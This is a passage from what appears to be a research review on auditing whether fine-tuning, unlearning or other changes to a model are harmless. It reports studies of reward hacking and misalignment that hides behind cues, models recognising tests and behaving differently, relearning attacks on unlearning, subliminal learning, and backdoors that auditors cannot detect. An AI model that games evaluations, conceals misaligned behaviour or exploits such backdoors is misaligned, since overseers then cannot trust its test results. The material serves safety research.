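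### An edit that costs 0.6 per cent

Li and colleagues also changed trained networks directly. At each position in the input, each attention head in a transformer computes weights over the positions so far and averages their activations using those weights. Li and colleagues forced every head to weight these positions equally and left the rest of the network unchanged. Disabling part of a network to find out what depends on it is called an ablation.

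In-distribution accuracy fell by only 0.6 per cent on average, so an auditor with a tolerance of 1 per cent would have passed the typical edited network. On the new strings, the same edit had large effects, moving some networks towards the nesting rule and others away from it. The effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated, at 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that can compensate for the missing attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

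The direction of the effect depended on the type of head. Some heads put most of their weight on "violations", the positions at which closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The ablation made networks with these heads follow the nesting rule less closely, as expected if the heads help to carry it out. Other heads, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, put their weight on violations only if the last position in the string is one, and otherwise on the remaining positions. Networks with sign-matching heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but the heads worked against it, since the networks followed the rule more closely once the ablation had disabled them.

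Intervening on a feature may have no effect on familiar prompts but a large effect on unfamiliar ones, which complicates the steering check that Bricken and colleagues recommend for candidate features. Li and colleagues conclude that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

### Predicting answers to unfamiliar inputs

A network's activations on familiar inputs might reveal which rule it follows, even when its outputs on those inputs don't. Li and colleagues looked for heads that separated violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the relevant in-distribution strings. Of the two- and three-layer networks with such a head, 96 per cent mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, about a third of the networks that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

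They then tested the prediction on networks held back from the analysis and measured it by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Predictions from the attention heads scored 0.85. Predictions from only a network's depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95 when the analysis had included other networks with the same settings. For settings it hadn't included, the heads predicted better, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.54.

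A second experiment used 79 larger transformers, differing essentially only in their random seeds, to turn English statements into yes/no questions. Moving the first auxiliary verb to the front of "My dog does bark" gives the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary, but the two rules give different questions for "My dog that doesn't bark does bite". All 79 models were perfect on the simpler kind of statement and split between the rules on the other kind. An attention pattern on the simpler statements again predicted which rule a model used, with an AUROC of 0.76. Ablating the heads that produced the pattern changed almost nothing on either kind of statement, so in these models the pattern indicated the rule but had no measurable role in producing it.

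Li and colleagues present this work as a proof of concept. Both tasks are artificial and have known rules, and the method relied on a large population of models to learn which patterns go with which rule. An auditor with one reference model and one changed model has no such population. Li and colleagues also expect single heads to matter less in larger models and interpretable patterns to be harder to find.

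In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) try to predict whether a model's answer to a new prompt is correct. Their method needs only that one model, mainly the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds, and earlier research had identified the intermediate results the model computes to do this. Huang and colleagues find the activations that carry these results and copy them from the new prompt into runs on other prompts, which the model has already answered correctly. If the outputs change as the known algorithm implies they should, the method predicts that the answer to the new prompt is correct.

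On the usual dollar prices, the simpler method of training a classifier on the activations at the last token of the prompt did better than copying, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When Huang and colleagues changed the currency format, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.627, while copying's fell only to 0.856. Someone who chose between the methods by their scores on the usual prices would therefore have picked the one that did much worse on the new format.

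Copying gave the best predictions in eight of ten such tests, which included typing errors, other languages and rephrased questions. On longer prompts in an instruction-following task, the model's own confidence predicted better, scoring 0.931 to copying's 0.860. Copying also requires someone to know roughly how the model solves the task. It had no clear advantage on MMLU, whose questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format.

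Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal how it will behave. The question-forming models are a counterexample if an AUROC of 0.76 counts as reliable. But Li and colleagues were predicting which rule a whole model follows, and a side effect of learning the rule is enough for that. Huang and colleagues were predicting whether a particular answer is correct, and for that it helps to check the computation that produced it.

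Descriptions of a model's internals depend on the inputs too. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine training data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for male doctors might represent the profession or the gender, and no example from that data could show which. They also cite a real case in which a feature associated with refusals in chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text. If a diff finds no change in a "refusal feature", that result may therefore apply only to the format in which researchers identified the feature.

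### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

A large language model can behave dangerously on some inputs and not on others. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models had learned to "reward hack", or get high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models had also become misaligned more broadly, behaving in harmful ways that their developers did not want. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave them safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 per cent of it remained on some agentic evaluations, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

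If the researchers had tested the models only on chat prompts, it would have seemed that safety training had restored them. They caught the problem because they also tested the models on agentic tasks. Dubiński and colleagues show that even broad evaluations can miss a problem if none of the prompts resemble the harmful training data.

They start from emergent misalignment, which researchers reported in 2025. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice when asked about unrelated topics. Developers can suppress this in several ways, such as mixing harmless examples in with the harmful ones or training on harmless data afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues applied these remedies and then asked the models eight open-ended questions, first in a standard form and then with a cue from the training data. The table gives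 the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and training | Standard questions | With a cue | The cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% | an instruction to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, same mixture | below 2.1% | 31.2% | the same instruction |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% on one question | a fishing trip instead of a road trip |
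| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near 0% | 0.41% | an instruction to answer as a Python string |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users request for teaching | near 0% | 7.1% | a remark that the answer is for a class |

The cue alone doesn't produce these misaligned answers. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave none even when told to reply as a Python string, and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned on secure code gave almost none with the classroom remark. The effect varies between models. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment with GPT-4o, only 0.3 per cent of answers with the cue were misaligned. Harmless training after the insecure code also removed much of the misalignment. At the remaining rate of 0.41 per cent, a test of 200 independent answers would include no misaligned ones 44 per cent of the time, even with the right cue.

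It can be hard to guess which cue will bring out a hidden behaviour. In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. Dubiński and colleagues tried to limit the harm with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts so that the unwanted behaviour looks requested. The instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in the distinctive format said "Hitler" 31 per cent of the time. After inoculation, most did so in at most 1 per cent of answers, but the rate was close to 100 per cent when the prompt contained the inoculating instruction. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. When the prompt asked the model to be funny when roleplaying,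 the rate was 0 for some seeds and 90 per cent for others.

Some forms of training reduced the problem. When another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also learned from written-out reasoning that explained the bad behaviour as harmless, the rate of misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. These experiments show that hidden conditions can arise without anyone planting a trigger. They were all small and used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how often the problem occurs in commercial models, which also go through large-scale reinforcement learning.

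Whether such a change counts as inert depends on who uses the model. Take the GPT-4o model from the first row of the table. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue and the rate of 22.3 per cent applies, the cue accounts for about 22 misaligned answers in 100,000. If a company builds the same model into a tool that always requests Python strings, it accounts for about 22,300. (Real requests to a coding tool would differ from the eight test questions, so the actual figure could be much lower or higher.)

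### Tests that look like tests

Even if an auditor covers every relevant subject, task and format, the test prompts may differ from real use in that they look like test prompts. If a model's outputs depend on this difference, the test results don't carry over to deployment. The auditor therefore needs to know how well models can tell test prompts from real ones, and whether this changes what they do.

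Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could tell evaluations from real use. They showed each model transcripts of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or an assessment. AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

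These figures measure what a model can do when asked directly, which may be more than it does unprompted, and they assume that the model answers honestly. The transcripts of real use come from public collections and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. The choice of transcripts also affects the results. Differences in which model wrote the replies accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, and every model tested rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

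A model can also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction in the activations separated benchmark prompts from real user chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark showed no sign of mentioning a test, and the activations barely predicted which responses did. The direction may partly reflect differences in style and subject between benchmark prompts and user chats. But when the researchers steered four of the models along it, those models mentioned tests more often, which suggests that the direction has something to do with testing. An auditor who searches only for explicit remarks could therefore underestimate how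 often models distinguish tests from real use.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert rule-breaking, and removing that reasoning increased it. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

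Test awareness matters most to a comparison of two models when training changes how readily a model recognises tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, compares an early and a late version of a model from one large training run. Signs of test awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. If the early version is the reference model and the late one is the changed model, identical good behaviour on a test is weaker evidence about the late version, because more of that behaviour may depend on recognising the test.

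### Prompts that resemble real use

An obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to do this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers built a simulated environment that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, as a researcher inside an AI company might use it. To check whether models could detect the simulation, they summarised tasks from their own staff's use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulated environment. Models then compared simulated sessions with real ones and had to tell which were simulated. Most did no better than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time.

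The simulation was less convincing when the task was suspicious. Souly and colleagues also used it for scenarios that gave a model the chance to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage, but the models could distinguish these sessions from ordinary use. Across the scenarios, with reasoning switched on, the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 per cent.

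Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still be valid when the task itself makes the model suspect it is being tested. If the same task came up in deployment, it would arouse the same suspicion, and the model would presumably behave as it did in the test. Suspicion caused by a badly simulated environment is worse, because it would disappear in deployment. The argument works only if the test uses tasks in the same proportions as deployment, which is hard to arrange for high-stakes work that nobody gives to models yet.

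Test prompts can also come from real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, propose using public chat data alongside hand-written prompts, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a related method, which deletes the last reply from a real conversation and has the new model write a replacement. This lets an auditor compare a reference model and a changed model on the same realistic prompts.

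But the earlier replies still come from the old model. *EvalDetectBench* found that the original model's identity affected how test-like a transcript looked even after another model had rewritten up to nine of its last messages. It recommends using conversations from the same model family, which should be easy to find when a developer has fine-tuned an existing model. A changed model may also steer later turns somewhere the recorded conversation never went, which is the feedback problem from the previous section.

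Realistic prompts also can't replace prompts designed to expose problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, recommends simulated deployment for finding new kinds of misbehaviour and estimating how common they will be, and keeps traditional evaluations for stress-testing and rare risks. A sample of ordinary conversations would include the fishing trips from the recipe experiment only as often as users mention them.

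## Models that give the same outputs but respond differently to later training

The two networks that compute 6x from different weights give the same output for every input, but a single training step makes their outputs differ. What a model learns from an example depends on how much its outputs change when its weights change, and comparing the two models' outputs doesn't measure this.

### One training step

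The separation can be much larger. The same kind of network, f(x) = a·b·x, computes x both with weights a = 1 and b = 1 and with weights a = 10 and b = 0.1. As before, each version takes one step of gradient descent on the input 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate (which scales the step) of 0.01. The desired output is now 2.

Both versions output 1, so both have an error of 1. The step changes each weight by the learning rate times the error times the *other* weight.

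| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | 1 and 1 | 10 and 0.1 |
| Change in a | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Change in b | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Weights after | 1.01 and 1.01 | 10.001 and 0.2 |
| Output for x = 1 | 1.0201 | 2.0002 |

The second version has all but finished learning. The first needs about 130 steps to come within 0.01 of the target.

For a small step, the output changes by roughly the learning rate times the error times (a² + b²). That sum is 2 for the first version and 100.01 for the second. The outputs depend only on the product a·b, so nobody can work out the sum from them.

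Some internal differences do stay inert under training. The weights 0.1 and 10 also compute x, and they give 2.0002 after the same step, because swapping a and b leaves a² + b² unchanged. Similarly, reordering the units in a layer of a larger network along with their connections changes neither what the network computes nor how it learns.

The distance between two models' weights predicts their response to later training no better than their outputs do. The weight pairs (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are 14 apart and learn identically, while (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are only 9 apart and learn very differently. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the related objection that weight distance can be large between models that behave alike, and that a small change in the weights can greatly alter behaviour.

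### A model trained to match one that never learned

This problem arises in unlearning, where developers fine-tune a model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability, ideally until its outputs match those of a model that never had it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) proves that two models whose outputs match perfectly on a dataset can still differ internally in ways that a simple linear readout can detect. But the proof doesn't show how such models will respond to further training.

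Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models they trained from scratch. Their reference model learned both a wanted and an unwanted ability. They trained a second model, the oracle, with the same architecture but on data without examples of the unwanted ability. Developers rarely have an oracle in practice, because they hope to avoid filtering all the data and training again.

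In the language setting, the wanted ability was English and the unwanted one was Korean. The models had 100 million parameters. The reference model trained on a billion tokens of each language, and the oracle trained on a billion tokens of English only.

The models in the arithmetic setting had 300 million parameters. The wanted ability was addition and subtraction, and the unwanted ability was multiplication and division, both presented as equations and short word problems. The reference model was trained on all four operations mixed with English web text, and it answered about 87 per cent of problems of either kind correctly. The oracle's training data had more English text in place of the multiplication and division.

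Lee and colleagues then trained two students to imitate the oracle, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. The training loss was the KL divergence between the oracle's predictions and the student's, measured on both wanted and unwanted material, so the students also learned to match the oracle's poor performance in Korean. In both settings, the divergence approached zero for both students.

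In the last stage, relearning, Lee and colleagues trained the oracle and both students on the unwanted material for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. They repeated this at ten learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and measured performance every five steps. At each measurement they kept the best result across the learning rates, as a determined attacker would.

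The student that started from the reference model relearned quickly in both settings, while the student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The ordering was the same at every learning rate.

A developer who compared only outputs would have judged both students equivalent to the oracle, but for the student with inherited weights, that judgement would have held only until someone trained it on Korean. These models are very small, and half of the language model's training data was Korean. Dangerous knowledge would be a far smaller part of what a commercial model learned, and the experiment doesn't establish how large the gap between the two students would be in such a model.

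### Whether a leftover difference could explain the result

A divergence that tends to zero can still be above zero, so the student with inherited weights may have kept a trace of Korean in its outputs that an average could easily hide. Suppose the oracle gives the correct Korean token a probability of one in a million, while the student gives it one in ten thousand. If their probabilities for all other tokens are in the same proportions, the divergence at that position is only about 0.0001 nats, but the student's loss on the token is 4.6 nats lower than the oracle's, which would give it a real head start.

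Still, researchers can check for a head start by measuring the loss on Korean text before the first relearning step. The other student also makes this explanation less likely, because it too matches the oracle only approximately, yet it relearns slowly. For a head start to explain the result, the leftover difference would have to favour Korean in one student and not in the other.

Very small differences in output can't directly make one language model learn much faster than another. At each position, the training signal for a token is its predicted probability, minus 1 if that token actually came next. If two models' probabilities differ by at most one in ten thousand, so do their training signals. But one model's outputs can move much further than the other's in response to the signal. In the two-weight network, a² + b² determines how far they move.

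The inherited weights are therefore the most plausible explanation. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by a member of the team, suggests that fine-tuning cuts the link between a prompt and the machinery that would answer it but leaves the machinery in place, so relearning only has to restore the link. The post says there is no formal argument for this. A direct test would be to continue the matching. If leftover output differences cause fast relearning, the gap between the students should close as the divergence falls.

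### Copying the behaviour into new weights

The slow student is the basis for a remedy that Lee and colleagues call Unlearn-and-Distill. A developer first suppresses the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distils the resulting model by training a new one, starting from random weights, to imitate its outputs. The new model learns to behave as if it lacked the ability, without inheriting the weights that support it.

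MaxEnt, one of the unlearning methods tested, pushes a model towards giving all tokens equal probability on unwanted text. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, and the loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99, but the model relearned Korean quickly. Distilled students relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle.

Distillation works only if the suppressed ability no longer shows in the outputs. After RMU, a method that pushes a model's activations in a random direction on unwanted text, the model had 6.8 per cent accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62 per cent on addition and subtraction. After MaxEnt, the figures were 1.3 and 80 per cent. The student distilled from the RMU model resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student, but better than the RMU model itself.

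The remedy is expensive, because the student takes as many training steps as the original model did. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the suppressed model's weights instead of discarding them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) · suppressed weights + α · β · noise

Here α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β scales the random noise. Distillation then repairs the model until it regains at least 95 per cent of its performance on the wanted tasks. A larger α makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60 to 80 per cent of the compute, and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. Robustness grew with the damage to the inherited weights, which is further evidence that those weights cause fast relearning.

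UNDO worked less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied it to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. With α = 0.25, relearning slowed, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 55 to 49 per cent. With α = 0.6, the value they had used in the small settings, accuracy fell to 25 per cent, the same as guessing on four-option questions. They attribute this to insufficient repair, because they had the resources to distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015 per cent of the amount Gemma was originally trained on.

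*Bitter Lessons* goes further and suggests that no method using little compute can robustly remove an ability. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) provides a partial counterexample. Its method changes how fine-tuning updates the weight matrices, and one of the resulting models stayed close to an oracle throughout relearning, without distillation. But the relearning used only 1 per cent of the full dataset, or a tenth of the material the model had unlearned, so a stronger attack might still reveal a difference between the model and the oracle.

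### Knowledge never learned and knowledge withheld

Larger models show a similar pattern, although researchers have not matched their outputs as closely. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms connected to dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage.

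For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the model trained on unfiltered data. This method fine-tunes a model to scramble the activations that harmful text produces while preserving the others. Before any further training, filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well. Circuit breaking suppressed slightly more knowledge on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and filtering suppressed slightly more when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

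O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the same subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training, which a few hundred steps or fewer usually undo. The attack on each model took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

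The same fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which leaves out the dangerous subject matter, did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could accidentally restore the suppressed knowledge. Other methods carry the same risk, according to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which cites earlier evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless tasks can undo unlearning.

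Despite their similar scores, these models behaved differently on some inputs even before the later training. When the prompt contained a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it, while those with circuit breaking tended not to. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the weights as oracle matching does, but it shows, at a scale closer to practical use, that models with similar scores can need very different amounts of training to regain an ability.

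In later experiments reported in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps of fine-tuning, or 13 million tokens of the unwanted material, to reach the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data. A model trained on strictly filtered data needed 350 steps and 92 million tokens, as did a model that had confined the unwanted knowledge to a designated set of weights during its original training.

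A model may also relearn slowly because it is worse at learning in general. *Beyond Data Filtering* checked for this by comparing the model with confined knowledge to filtered models whose training had stopped early, which left them just as poor at general text. Late in fine-tuning, the curve of the model with confined knowledge converged with that of a weakly filtered model, so some of its apparent resistance may come from general weakness.

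Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were filtered, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. They also found filtering 10 times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

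A model can even be harder to teach than one that never saw the material. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject while the model learns everything else. The resulting models had substantially more difficulty learning the subject than models trained on filtered data alone. A changed model that matches an oracle's outputs may therefore learn faster or more slowly than the oracle.

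### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the cases so far, the extra training either taught the unwanted ability directly or happened to revive it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described another effect, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appear unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

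Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers in the right format and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often than before.

*Bitter Lessons* reports that transmission fails when teacher and student come from different base models. Adding a third weight to the two-weight network helps show why shared starting weights matter. The network now has two outputs, a·b for the numbers and a·c for the fondness for cats, and all three weights start at 1. In the teacher, a has increased to 1.1, so both outputs are 1.1.

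A student that starts with all weights at 1 trains on only the first output, in small steps, until that output reaches 1.1. Both a and b rise to about 1.049, and so does the second output, although no training example included it. That increase is almost half the teacher's. Another student starts with weights of 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so its two outputs are also 1 and 1. The same training raises b to 0.11 but hardly changes a, and the second output ends at 1.00001. The two students started with identical outputs and trained on the same data, but only the first noticeably picked up the trait.

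A more general argument applies to students that start from the teacher's original weights. Suppose the teacher has moved away from those weights by a small amount Δ. Its outputs have changed by approximately JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with the weights. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of this movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to ‖JΔ‖², which is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, whatever inputs it trains on. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. It may or may not pick up the trait, depending on how its weights are arranged.

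The argument covers one small training step, and a full training run can end differently. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they adjusted all the weights of open models. It appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves resources by restricting the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices. The effect also depended on the width of those matrices, called the rank. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, with weaker effects at much lower or higher ranks.

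The system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) made an even larger difference. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9 per cent when tested with no system prompt. When the researchers trained a student at rank 8 with a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT, the rates were 97.9 per cent with that prompt and 0.9 per cent with Qwen's usual one.

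Nief and colleagues' conclusion that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of LoRA settings may be too general. Cloud and colleagues saw their strongest and most consistent effects in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Even a fragile effect matters for claims about inertness, because it means that what a model learns depends partly on its own weights, so inspecting the training data alone can't show what it will learn.

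### Stating the training conditions

A claim that a change is inert under later training must specify the training data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tested how unlearned models responded to training on several data mixtures. Training on a mix of unwanted and wanted material restored the most unlearned material, while single sources and indirectly related text restored little. An auditor who tried only the weaker mixtures would have overestimated how thorough the unlearning was.

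A test that includes too little further training can pass a model that would fail with more. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) reports on a model from which researchers had removed a deceptive behaviour. After relearning on ten training pairs, the model showed the behaviour only 2.2 per cent of the time in one run and 3.3 per cent in another. After 25 pairs, the rate was 88.3 per cent.

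Comparing models at a single learning rate can also mislead. At a rate of 0.03 instead of 0.01, the fast version of the two-weight network overshoots. Its output goes from 1 to 4 and then to −2, while the slow version's output rises steadily from 1 to 1.06 and then to 1.12. After the second step, the fast version seems unable to learn. Trying several rates and keeping the best result, as Lee and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

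The claim also needs to specify the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. *Distance Is Not Enough* found that plain stochastic gradient descent, at the learning rate it used, recovered nothing from any model, including one that had never seen the unwanted material. Another optimiser, Adafactor, ruined every model's general performance, so neither could distinguish robust from superficial unlearning. In the two-weight network, the common optimiser Adam makes a first step of the same size for every weight, regardless of the gradient's size. After one such step at a learning rate of 0.01, the outputs are 1.0201 and 1.1011, a much smaller gap than gradient descent produced.

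Let T be a training procedure, consisting of the data in a fixed order, an optimiser, a learning rate and a number of steps. The change is inert under a stated set of procedures if, for every T in the set, the two models remain within the tolerance after each is trained with T. For ordinary fine-tuning or compression, the second model is the reference model, so a developer can run the comparison immediately. For unlearning, the second model should be an oracle, which requires a full training run. Without an oracle, an auditor can report how much training it took to restore an ability, but not whether a model that had never learned it would have needed more.

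## How the threat model changes the test

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever knows about it change a model's output at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduces the idea with the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the network on applications it has set aside and finds it as accurate as promised. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits at the end of the loan amount, and it sells this service to customers.

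If the right digits turn up by chance in one application in a billion, any average difference between the original and changed models over typical applications will be practically zero, but a customer who has paid for the digits will get the loan on the first attempt.

A passed test is also weaker evidence that a change is inert if someone may have deliberately added a difference in behavior. Nobody chooses where an accidental difference falls, so a large sample of ordinary inputs has some chance of hitting it. Someone who plants a difference can put it where testers are unlikely to look, so the auditor should expect a pass whether or not there is a backdoor.

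Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model trained on the altered collection was then more likely to answer "cat" whenever they added a hat to another picture. Similarly, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a model trained on the original collection answer "tennis ball". An attacker can exploit either weakness, so an auditor who worries about attackers has to look for natural weaknesses as well as planted ones.

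### What people can do with the model

Ordinary users of a hosted model send whatever inputs their work requires and aren't looking for differences between the original model and the changed one. For them, the average difference is the right test, provided that the auditor measures it on real use and gives serious errors extra weight.

An adversary who can only send queries still chooses the inputs, so it no longer matters how often they normally occur. For the same effort, the best attack on the changed model should do no more harm than the best attack on the reference model. Requiring identical answers on every input would be too strict, because almost any fine-tuning changes some answers, and most of these changes are useless to an attacker.

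If the adversary has no inside knowledge, an auditor can estimate this by having testers attack both models with the same access and budget. The estimate is useless against someone who planted the difference or bought the key to it, because that person doesn't have to search. The auditor then needs a guarantee that covers every input the service accepts. The toy network would have one if the service rejected all inputs above 10.

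An adversary who holds the weights can remove such a filter, fine-tune the model or edit it directly. Changing the toy network's threshold from 10 to 0 leaves the reference model (w = 0) computing x, but makes the changed model (w = 5) compute 6x for every positive input. Equal outputs on every input are therefore not enough. The changed model must also be no more useful to the adversary than the reference model after any modification the adversary has the resources to make to either. The relearning experiments test one part of this requirement. Reordering the units in a layer meets all of it, because every edit to one model then has an exact counterpart in the other. Even without an adversary, a model can match its reference when shipped and diverge from it after compression.

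### Backdoors that no feasible inspection finds

Goldwasser and colleagues prove two kinds of result, which differ in how much access the auditor has to the model. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and see the outputs. A white-box auditor also receives a complete description of the model, including its weights.

The black-box theorem shows that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that an auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored version cannot find even one input on which they differ in a feasible amount of computing time. Using a secret key, the attacker can slightly alter any input to change the output. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of computer security already does. Having the reference model, which usually makes an audit easier, doesn't help here if the auditor can only compare outputs.

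If no feasible search finds a difference between the original and changed models, an outsider without the key can't find one either. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that seeing other people's doctored inputs doesn't enable anyone to doctor a new one. The same change can therefore be inert against every outsider but dangerous when used by someone who has the key.

The white-box theorem is narrower, covering two simple kinds of model that learn from randomly generated features, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who receives the weights and the training data can't feasibly tell the model from a clean one, if certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave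 open whether other popular training algorithms allow the same attack, so the theorem doesn't establish a limit on inspecting today's language models.

The theorem doesn't directly cover model diffing either, because its auditor has no reference model from before the tampering. Training a clean model for comparison wouldn't help, since the theorem already allows the auditor to do that.

Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can make a black-box undetectable backdoor survive a little further training. They leave open whether an attacker can do the same with a white-box one.

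### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Even when it is infeasible to tell whether a model has a backdoor, a defender may be able to recognise the trigger when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility as a game. All the functions in the game take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1, and they belong to an agreed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

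1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and an original function f from the class.
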